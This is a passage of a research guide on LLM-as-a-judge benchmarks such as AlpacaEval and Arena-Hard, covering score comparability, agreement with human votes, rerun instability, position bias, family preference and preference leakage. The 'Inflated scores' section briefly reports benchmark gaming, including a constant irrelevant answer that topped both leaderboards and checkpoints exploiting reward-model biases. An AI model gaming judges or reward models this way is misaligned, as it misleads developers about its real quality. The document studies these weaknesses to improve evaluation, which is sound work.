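| **Prompts** | 805 | 500 | 750 (500 hard, 250 creative writing) |
| **Baseline** | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| **Judge** | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard, or GPT-4.1 |
| **Verdict** | Probability, one random order | Five levels, both orders | Five levels, both orders |
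| **Correction** | Length | Style, added later | Style |

Yorke counts 253 coding prompts and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard section. Many of these have correct answers, so a high score there is mainly evidence of technical skill. The creative writing section is closer to the open-ended requests that reward models are built to judge. A model's scores on the two sections can differ widely, as they did for Amazon's Rufus-Air.

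### Why scores from different set-ups don't compare

"Arena-Hard score" can mean several different measurements. Lushtaku and colleagues tested eight open models on all three sets of prompts with one judge, Gemma-4-31B-IT, and one way of scoring. These are half of the results:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78% | 81% | 50% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54% | 53% | 15% |
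| SmolLM3-3B | 28% | 24% | 4% |
| Apertus-8B | 9% | 13% | 2% |

Olmo-3-7B-Think scores lower in the third column than in the second because the prompts are different and the opponent is stronger. Scores therefore can't be compared across benchmarks, although all three benchmarks rank the eight models in the same order, apart from ties.

Changing the baseline alone can change a model's win rate. Suppose a model is 200 Elo points above one baseline and wins 76% of comparisons with it. Against a second baseline 300 points stronger than the first, the same model is 100 points behind and wins 36%.

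The score also depends on the judge. Dubois and colleagues had three judges score the same models on AlpacaEval. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 won 30.2% of comparisons according to GPT-4 Turbo, 20.5% according to Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% according to Mistral Large. Again, the ranking of the models stayed the same. *S-SPPO* (2026), a paper on training a model against its own earlier versions, keeps AlpacaEval's prompts and baseline but uses more than one judge, so it reports more than one "AlpacaEval 2.0" result for the same model.

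*LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, could not compare its results with earlier Arena-Hard v0.1 scores because GPT-4 Turbo had judged those. It rescored the published models with GPT-4.1 on both v0.1 and v2.0, and left Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* uses AlpacaEval's prompts with its own choice of judge and reference answers, and warns that neither its raw nor its length-controlled figures are comparable with the public leaderboard or other papers.

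The scores reproduce fairly well when the method stays the same. Yorke rescored GPT-4.1 mini with Arena-Hard v2.0's own method and got 48.0%, compared with the published 48.6%. However, many individual verdicts change from one run to the next.

A developer who wants to compare a new model with a published one should therefore obtain the published model's answers and score both models in the same set-up. Lushtaku and colleagues recommend the same, and add that closed judges are a further obstacle because their owners can update them without notice or retire them, after which nobody can repeat the original test.

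### How well the rankings match human votes

The evidence that either benchmark reflects human preferences comes from comparing its rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Chen and colleagues explain that the site chooses which two models a visitor sees and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the result. The votes are still imperfect. Dubois and colleagues call them a "silver standard" because visitors may notice surface features more readily than factual errors.

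Researchers usually report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rank orders and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Study | Models | Human ranking | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 2024 | 38 | Ordinary | 0.98 | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 20 | Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 20 | Hard prompts, style-controlled | 0.88 | 0.95 (0.99 with style control) |
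| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 23 | Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.94 (0.86 with style control) |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 23 | Style-controlled | 0.75 | 0.91 (0.88 with style control) |

At release, length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the human ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the improvement could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Arena-Hard's best-known figure, a 98.6% correlation, applies when both the benchmark and the human ranking have style control. That figure also benefits from the benchmark's prompts coming from the same site as the human votes.

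Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with Chatbot Arena's rankings from April 2025 and found weaker agreement. The second column of their main table gives the figures for each benchmark alone, 0.905 for Arena-Hard and 0.746 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. The first column gives 0.946 and 0.925, but it averages each benchmark's ranking with the ranking from IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

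IFEval alone, which checks instructions such as word limits and uses no judge, reached a correlation of 0.919, higher than either benchmark. This can happen even if users don't mainly care about word limits, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything. Any good test of general ability will therefore rank a varied group of models in roughly the order people prefer, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that the judge has learnt people's tastes.

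Correcting for style also no longer helped. Length control lowered AlpacaEval's correlation with the human ranking from 0.761 to 0.746, and style control lowered Arena-Hard's from 0.905 to 0.882, even though that ranking was itself style-controlled. With 23 models, these differences are too small to show that the corrections do harm, but they don't support the idea that the corrected score is always closer to human opinion.

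Some mismatches were large. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate was 44.9% for Gemma 2 9B and 39.2% for Llama 3.1 405B, although voters had ranked the Llama model 52 places higher. Liu and colleagues think the correlations fell because their models were stronger and harder to tell apart than those in earlier studies. Lushtaku and colleagues give a similar reason for the lower correlations in their tests. Developers training for the benchmarks could also have lowered the correlations, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

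The correlation also depends on the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on Arena-Hard, the correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro but fell to 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. If a developer uses its own judge in one of these benchmarks, the published correlation is no longer evidence that the score matches human votes, even if the prompts and formula stay the same. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* acknowledges this about its own set-up, noting that the 0.98 correlation was measured with AlpacaEval's default judge and reference answers.

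Even a very high correlation is weak evidence that a benchmark gets close comparisons right. Swapping every neighbouring pair in a ranking of 20 models (1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th and so on) reverses ten close comparisons, yet the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.985 with the original. Li and colleagues therefore also scored benchmarks on individual pairs of models. A benchmark gained a point when it agreed with the voters, lost one when it disagreed, and got nothing when either the benchmark or the votes could not separate the two models with confidence. Averaged over all pairs, Arena-Hard scored 90.9% on the ordinary ranking. MT-Bench, an older benchmark with only 80 questions, scored 26.6% despite a correlation of 0.90.

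All these studies compare finished models, mostly from different developers. During training, a developer compares checkpoints of one model, which differ less and may have learnt to exploit a reward model with the same biases as the judge. None of the correlations in the table measures how reliable the benchmark is for comparing such checkpoints.

### Inflated scores

A model can also score well because its training data resembled the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, reports that raising the share of the site's data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper argues that this gives the companies that receive most of the data an unfair advantage, and estimates that 61.4% of the data went to makers of proprietary models.

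The operators of Chatbot Arena publicly disputed the paper's conclusions. The experiment's win rate came from a model judge on 500 fixed prompts, so it doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the new model by a similar margin. Some of the gain may still be real, because Chatbot Arena's data consist of real requests, and a model trained on them may have become more useful to people who ask similar things. But Arena-Hard can't measure how much of the improvement carries over to other requests, because its prompts also come from Chatbot Arena.

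A developer with an in-house reward model faces the risk even without copying test questions. In their experiments on length, for example, Li, Lou and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena prompts and then tested on Arena-Hard. Their comparison between methods is still fair, since both methods had the same prompts, but the gain may not be the same size elsewhere.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt achieved top-ranked scores on both benchmarks. An unexpectedly high score is therefore a reason to read the model's answers before announcing the result.

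### What developers use the benchmarks for in 2026

AlpacaEval's judge and baseline both date from November 2023, and the best models of 2026 are far stronger than either. Researchers now use the benchmarks mainly to compare training methods on smaller models, with everything else held fixed.

*LSC-DPO* still uses AlpacaEval 2 as a main evaluation, with the length-controlled win rate as its primary result. *AERO* (2026), a paper on collecting preference labels more efficiently, does the same for its external evaluation. An outside check was especially valuable there because the paper's other main score comes from the same reward model that supplied its training labels. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, AERO had the highest raw score. After style control, its score was not clearly different from that of online DPO or even the starting model, and two of the other trained models ranked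 below the starting model. The paper presents its Arena-Hard scores only as comparisons within the study.

Larger test suites include Arena-Hard as a measure of chat ability alongside other tests. *RSI Arena* (2026), in which AI agents train a base model to become an assistant, reports Arena-Hard v2 scores with results from mathematics, coding and knowledge tests, and also collects human votes. NVIDIA's own trained version of the model scored 12.0 on Arena-Hard v2 and the best agent's version scored 11.2, while the other nine ranged from 1.9 to 5.9. Small differences can be important when scores are this close to zero. If the scores followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between 1.9 and 5.9 would equal about 200 Elo points, while the gap between 50 and 54 would equal about 28.

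## How stable a judge's verdicts are

A judge's verdicts may change when a developer repeats the same test, swaps the order of the two answers, or rewords the instructions. The developer can check for these problems by running the judge again. Verdicts that stay the same every time may still be wrong, and checking for that requires human labels or questions with known answers.

### Running the same test twice

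Yorke measured how much verdicts change when the answers stay fixed, using the 500 prompts in the hard section of Arena-Hard v2.0. The candidate was GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline was o3-mini. The judge was a single dated version of GPT-4.1, run at temperature zero so that it should always pick its most likely next token.

Yorke wrote eight sets of instructions by combining three choices:

- **Criteria.** The judge used Arena-Hard's own criteria or put accuracy first.
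- **Output.** It reasoned before its verdict or returned only a label.
- **Description.** It received no description of the task or read that the prompts came from coding assistance.

Yorke ran Arena-Hard's default setup three times and each of the others twice, for a total of 17 runs, all on one day. As usual with Arena-Hard, the judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. Yorke coded each verdict from −2 (baseline much better) to +2 (candidate much better) and averaged the two scores for each pair. A positive average counted as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie.

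The candidate's score varied little across the default setup's three runs, at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points out of 100. However, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another, a share called the test–retest disagreement. Across all 17 runs, only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results (26.4%) kept the same outcome.

Most verdicts that changed on a rerun moved into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts. Close calls were the least stable. Prompts that averaged zero in a separate run changed outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% of those that averaged at least 1.5 in either direction.

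Even a one-point change can alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke scored the three default runs using Arena-Hard's own method and ranked them against published results for 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th.

Yorke deliberately chose two models that were almost evenly matched, so 21.2% is probably high for an ordinary comparison. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found lower rates with a more varied group of ten models. Each of four judges compared the same stored answers with the benchmark's baseline ten times, again at temperature zero. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts:

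| Judge | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These rates are for single verdicts in one order, while each of Yorke's outcomes combines two verdicts and can change if either verdict does. The cloud service may also have lowered Ayyagari's rates by returning stored responses.

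A judge's output can vary even at temperature zero because a cloud service processes many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word early in the judge's reasoning. Ayyagari considers this a likely cause but did not test it.

With Gemini as the judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed between runs at least half the time. The choice of prompts still caused more uncertainty than the judge did. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate, and the number would still have been six with a perfectly repeatable judge. For a developer that wants a more precise ranking, adding prompts is therefore usually a better first step than adding reruns.

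### Why changes cancel in the total

A total can stay still while the verdicts behind it move, because some changes help the candidate and others hurt it. Here is an invented test with ten prompts, where a win earns one point and a tie half a point:

| Prompts | Run 1 | Run 2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | Tie | −0.5 |
| 2 | Tie | Win | +0.5 |
| 3 | Loss | Tie | +0.5 |
| 4 | Tie | Loss | −0.5 |
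| 5–7 | Win | Win | 0 |
| 8–10 | Loss | Loss | 0 |
| **Score** | **50%** | **50%** | **0** |

Four of the ten outcomes changed, but the score did not. Much the same happened between the first two runs of Yorke's default setup, where the outcome changed on 105 prompts, moving towards the candidate on 56 and towards the baseline on 49.

This helps a developer that only wants to know which model is better. It helps less when the verdicts become preference labels, because the reward model learns from each pair separately. The reward model can average out random mistakes, but it needs more similar pairs to do so. Since most reruns move pairs into or out of a tie, a developer that drops ties would also get a different training set each time.

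A more serious problem arises when both answers are right. Yorke checked three such pairs, and for each one some setups picked the candidate while others picked the baseline or called a tie. Yorke suggests that labelling one answer the winner in such a pair may teach the reward model to favour a style of presentation, but did not train a reward model to test this.

Repeating each comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a test in which two older OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and it took 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Most developers may need fewer repeats, because the answers in this test were close in quality and the temperature was 1, which adds randomness. The test was also small, and because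 the order of the answers varied, position bias may account for some of the disagreement.

Since clear wins rarely change, it would be cheaper to judge every pair once in each order and repeat only the close ones.

### Changing the instructions or the judge

Some verdicts change when a judge is rerun with the same instructions, so verdicts will also differ between two sets of instructions even if the wording has no effect. To correct for this, Yorke took the share of outcomes that differed between two setups and subtracted the average of their test–retest disagreements. For the label-only setup, the excess is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2, or 28.2 percentage points.

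| Setup compared with the default | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Setup's own test–retest disagreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

Putting accuracy first barely changed the score, but it changed more outcomes than a rerun would. The coding description had a small effect, mainly on the mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly.

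The label-only judge was much more repeatable than the default, but that does not necessarily make it a better judge, because its share of ties was also higher, at 43.5% compared with 18.5%. Some of those ties may reflect a preference for the first answer shown rather than a judgement that the answers were equal. If the judge calls the first answer slightly better in both orders, the two verdicts average to zero and count as a tie. The label-only instructions also no longer told the judge to write its own answer and look for errors, so removing the explanation may not have caused the difference.

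In an earlier set of runs, Yorke kept the default instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The score changed by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes changed, 19 percentage points more than in a repeat of the default setup. The weighted kappa between the two judges was 0.435, compared with 0.763 between runs of GPT-4.1. A new judge that matches an old judge's total score may therefore still produce different preference labels.

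### Position bias

To measure position bias, a developer shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same position both times, and so chooses a different answer each time.

Random mistakes cause some reversals too. If a judge picks the answer it generally favours with probability *p* each time, and its mistakes are independent, it reverses with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and can't exceed 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 55.4% for judges from four model families, which is above that limit and so suggests position bias.

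Rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order shows how often its verdicts change at random. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) ran this test on judges that compare edited images. One judge reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images swapped places, but only 10.5% when nothing changed.

Prompt layout can determine which position benefits. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The researchers kept each summary to about a tenth of its article's length to reduce the effect of length. When the judges had to pick a winner, they reversed their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs.

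When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary was shown first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever was shown second in both orders for 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Reordering a judge's prompt template can therefore reverse its position bias, so a developer should measure the bias again after reordering the template.

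A judge can also be highly repeatable and strongly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. The table shows four of the judges. A repeatability of 1 is perfect, and lean is how far the share of verdicts favoring one position is from half. Both measures come from MT-Bench, as do the figures for swapping the answers.

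| Judge | Repeatability | Lean towards one position | Verdicts changed by swapping | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 0.578 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 0.715 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 0.875 |

Swapping the order of the answers changed about as many verdicts for MiniMax M2.7 as for Qwen 3 8B, but probably for different reasons. Qwen gives nearly identical verdicts when the test is repeated and strongly favours one position, which suggests bias. MiniMax barely favours either position and is the least consistent of the four judges across repeated runs, so many of its changes are probably random. Repeating the test should help with MiniMax, but would mostly reproduce Qwen's bias.

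### What judging both orders removes

Judging each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either model overall, but it doesn't show which answer the judge would have picked without the bias. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. On 60 it chooses based on the content of the answers, picking the candidate 36 times and the baseline 24 times. On the other 40 it picks whichever answer comes first.

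| Method | Candidate's win rate |
|---|---|
| Candidate always first | 76% |
| Candidate always second | 36% |
| Both orders, reversals counted as ties | 56% |
| Both orders, reversals dropped | 60% of 60 pairs |

Counting reversals as ties pulls the score towards 50%. Dropping them avoids this, but *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that keeping only consistent winners "filters rather than resolves this instability". The 60 remaining pairs may not be typical, and people might have had clear preferences on the other 40.

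Graded verdicts keep information that a rule comparing only winners would discard. If the judge calls the candidate much better in one order and slightly worse in the other, the scores of +2 and −1 average to +0.5, a weak preference for the candidate.

AlpacaEval judges each pair of responses once, in a random order, which takes half as many verdicts as judging both orders. Over many prompts, neither model gains an advantage from its position, but individual verdicts may still depend on position. This is acceptable when computing a win rate but risky when using the verdicts as preference labels.

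Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges declare a tie made their verdicts differ more often between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a tie in one order but not the other. Verdicts differed least when judges could declare a tie and also wrote an analysis of the summaries before assessing consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency separately. Disagreement was then 44% to 65% lower than when judges assessed those qualities without either step.

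Much of that agreement consisted of ties. The judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called a tie in both orders in 51% to 67%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether people would have considered those summaries equally good.

### High agreement and a modest kappa

In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.511. Kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for all 21 judges.

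The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If chance agreement were one third, as the paper assumes, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties are the other likely reason, because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

An invented set of 100 comparisons shows how much this can matter. The judge never calls a tie:

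| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Judge calls a tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person picks A** | 34 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| **Person picks B** | 6 | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| **Person calls a tie** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Without the human ties, the judge agrees with people on 68 of 80 comparisons, or 85%. With them, it agrees on 68 of 100. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.40, so

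$$\kappa = \frac{0.68 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} \approx 0.47$$

If both calculations left out the ties, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70. The judge is therefore fairly good at picking a winner when people see one, but it can't recognize the ties. That weakness matters most when a developer compares two similar models. A reported kappa is hard to interpret unless the developer also says how it treated ties.

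A judge's agreement on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least one benchmark of each kind.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

Judges may recognise good answers much better than bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

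Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. With 925 valid and 75 invalid pieces of feedback, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and rejects 25% of the invalid ones is right about 90.7% of the time, while a judge that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.24 for the first judge and zero for the second.

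Leniency also makes models look more similar than they are. Suppose 90% of one model's feedback is valid and 80% of another's is. The same judge would accept 93.9% of the first model's feedback and 91.8% of the second's, so a ten-point difference would shrink to about two points. A developer can correct for this if it has measured the judge's error rates against human labels.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the judges were lenient. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

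The study covers one coding task and models from 2025 or earlier. The judge also graded outputs one at a time. In a comparison, it may be equally lenient towards both answers, so its leniency may not change which one it prefers. But if only one answer contains an error and the judge misses it, the judge can prefer that answer for its style.

Newer judges do much better when they are given the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 600 answers to very hard questions with the verified solutions provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure may slightly overstate their accuracy, because the researchers treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of their judge setups agreed on it. Matching an answer to a known solution is also easier than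 finding an error in open-ended feedback.

The prompt affected the kind of mistakes these judges made more than the number. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers. With detailed instructions and examples, that share fell to 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed. Developers choosing a prompt should therefore count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

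When a program can check an answer, the developer should use it instead of relying on the judge. One of the Arena-Hard prompts in Yorke's study was a programming problem with three worked examples. The candidate's program failed all three and the baseline's passed them all, but in one run the default judge gave the candidate a decisive win. When Yorke repeated the run three months later, the judge reversed its verdict.

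## Judges that favour related models

A self-built judge usually starts from an existing language model, which is often related to some of the chat models the judge compares. The judge may then show self-preference, favouring its own answers more than their quality warrants, or family preference, doing the same for answers by related models.

Both biases are hard to measure because a judge may have good reason to pick its own answers. If a strong model picks its own answers over a weak model's 80% of the time, they may well be better 80% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that the usual measure, which compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers, does not separate bias from quality.

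### When the preference is deserved

Tasks with checkable answers offer one way to separate the two. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. The researchers checked the verdicts on questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly.

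Models that were better at a task generally picked their own answers more often, and were also more accurate judges. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. The figure for a Llama 3 model of similar size was 95.2%. On the other two tasks, both models' figures were between 81% and 89%.

Strong models are rarely wrong, however, so these percentages are a poor measure of how they judge their own mistakes. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. A judge can favour most of its own wrong answers even when nearly all its votes for itself are correct. Suppose a judge answers 95 problems correctly and gets another 5 wrong, all of which its rival gets right. If it picks its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of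 the 5, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself (96%) are correct, but it has also picked 80% of its wrong answers.

A judge that backs its own wrong answer isn't necessarily showing self-preference either. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, no matter who wrote the wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* When a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and had the judge compare again. They counted only the extra support the judge gave its own answer over the replacement as self-preference.

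| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answers | Extra support compared with other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

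In the first row, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 points. That figure is based on only 20 problems.

Roytburg and colleagues reran the tests from four earlier papers on 37,448 queries. With the control, 51% of the earlier findings (each the result for one judge on one set of tasks) remained statistically significant. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

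After the control, the bias remained significant for only 2 of 11 judges in mathematics, but for 5 of 8 on open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, where the three exceptions were the smallest models. The AlpacaEval evidence is weaker, though, because other language models decided which answers were worse. The control may also subtract some real bias, because the judge may have favoured the substitute answer too if it came from a related model.

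### Measuring family preference

*Who Judges Matters*, from September 2026, directly tests whether judges favour related models. The researchers collected answers to 194 prompts from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs of families × 2 orders × 4 judges). The answers from a judge's own family came from a related model, never from the judge itself.

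An answer earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. If a judge named different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a point. The table shows each family's average, as a percentage:

| Family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Family preference | Misleading within-judge figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
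| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The last column shows the bias a developer would estimate by looking at one judge at a time. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% and the other families' answers an average of 46.0%, so it seems biased by 16 points. But judges from the other families also gave Qwen's answers a high score, 54.4%, so comparing judges on the same answers gives a bias of 7.6 points (62.0 − 54.4). The reverse happens with Yi, whose judge seems impartial because it gave Yi's answers about half the points, even though the other judges gave them less. The within-judge figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability, so they mostly measured which family wrote the best answers.

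The average family preference was 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). A related judge probably scores answers less than 6.7 points above a neutral judge, because the other three judges each favoured a rival family and so marked the answers down. If all four biases are equally strong, a related judge adds about 5 points and an unrelated one subtracts about 1.7.

Adjusting for length, similarity of style and estimated quality barely changed the result. Adjusting for human verdicts on 248 of the pairs also made little difference, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48). The size of the effect is less certain than its direction: it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 other reasonable ways of running the analysis, and fell to 3.7 without the Qwen judge.

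Position bias is one reason the size of the family preference is hard to estimate. The four judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts overall when the answer order was swapped, with Qwen reversing 42.1% and Gemma 78.8%. Scoring the reversed pairs as draws hides any family preference on them. Family preference was 21.1 points among the pairs with consistent verdicts, but this isn't a better estimate, because those pairs aren't typical and more of them come from the judges that reversed less often.

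The preference may come partly from familiarity. The researchers measured how predictable each judge found the opening of each answer. On average, a judge gave each token a probability of about 50% if a related model had written the answer and about 25% if not. When they controlled for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a judge may find an answer predictable for the same reasons that make it good. But it fits the findings of *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), which found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and showed that judges rated predictable text more highly than people did.

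A bias of this size could easily reorder a leaderboard. In May 2026, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten were smaller than 6.7 points, and the median gap was 1.09. This comparison is only rough, because the study's points and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates measure different things.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour an unrelated chat model that has learnt from answers written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the copies against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompts. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B.

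The leakage score measures how much higher a copy's win rate is with its own teacher as the judge, relative to its average across both judges. Suppose GPT-4o gives its copy a win rate of 60% against Gemini's copy, and Gemini gives the same copy 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the score is 20% rather than 10 percentage points. If Gemini favours its own copy to the same extent, the score for the pair is also 20%.

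The researchers used the GPT-4o and Gemini copies of Mistral-7B to compare three kinds of relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship | Example | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o writes the answers and judges the result | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | A model trained on GPT-4o's answers writes new ones, and GPT-4o judges | 19.3% (same prompts), 22.3% (new prompts) |
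| Same family, close versions | GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same family, distant versions | GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The inheritance result is awkward for developers because the bias passed almost intact through an intermediate model, and a developer may not know which models its data supplier learnt from.

Some comparisons showed little or no leakage. Between the GPT-4o and Llama copies, the score was −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. The score measures only differences between the two judges, so it may have been low because GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers.

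Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. Rewriting had less effect on the Llama and Gemini pair.

The score also depends on how the chat model learns from the related model. Fine-tuning on the related model's answers produced the 23.6% score, but DPO on its preference labels produced only 5.2%. The labels convey only which of two answers the related model preferred, so they pass on less of its style than its written answers do.

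### When data, reward and judge share an origin

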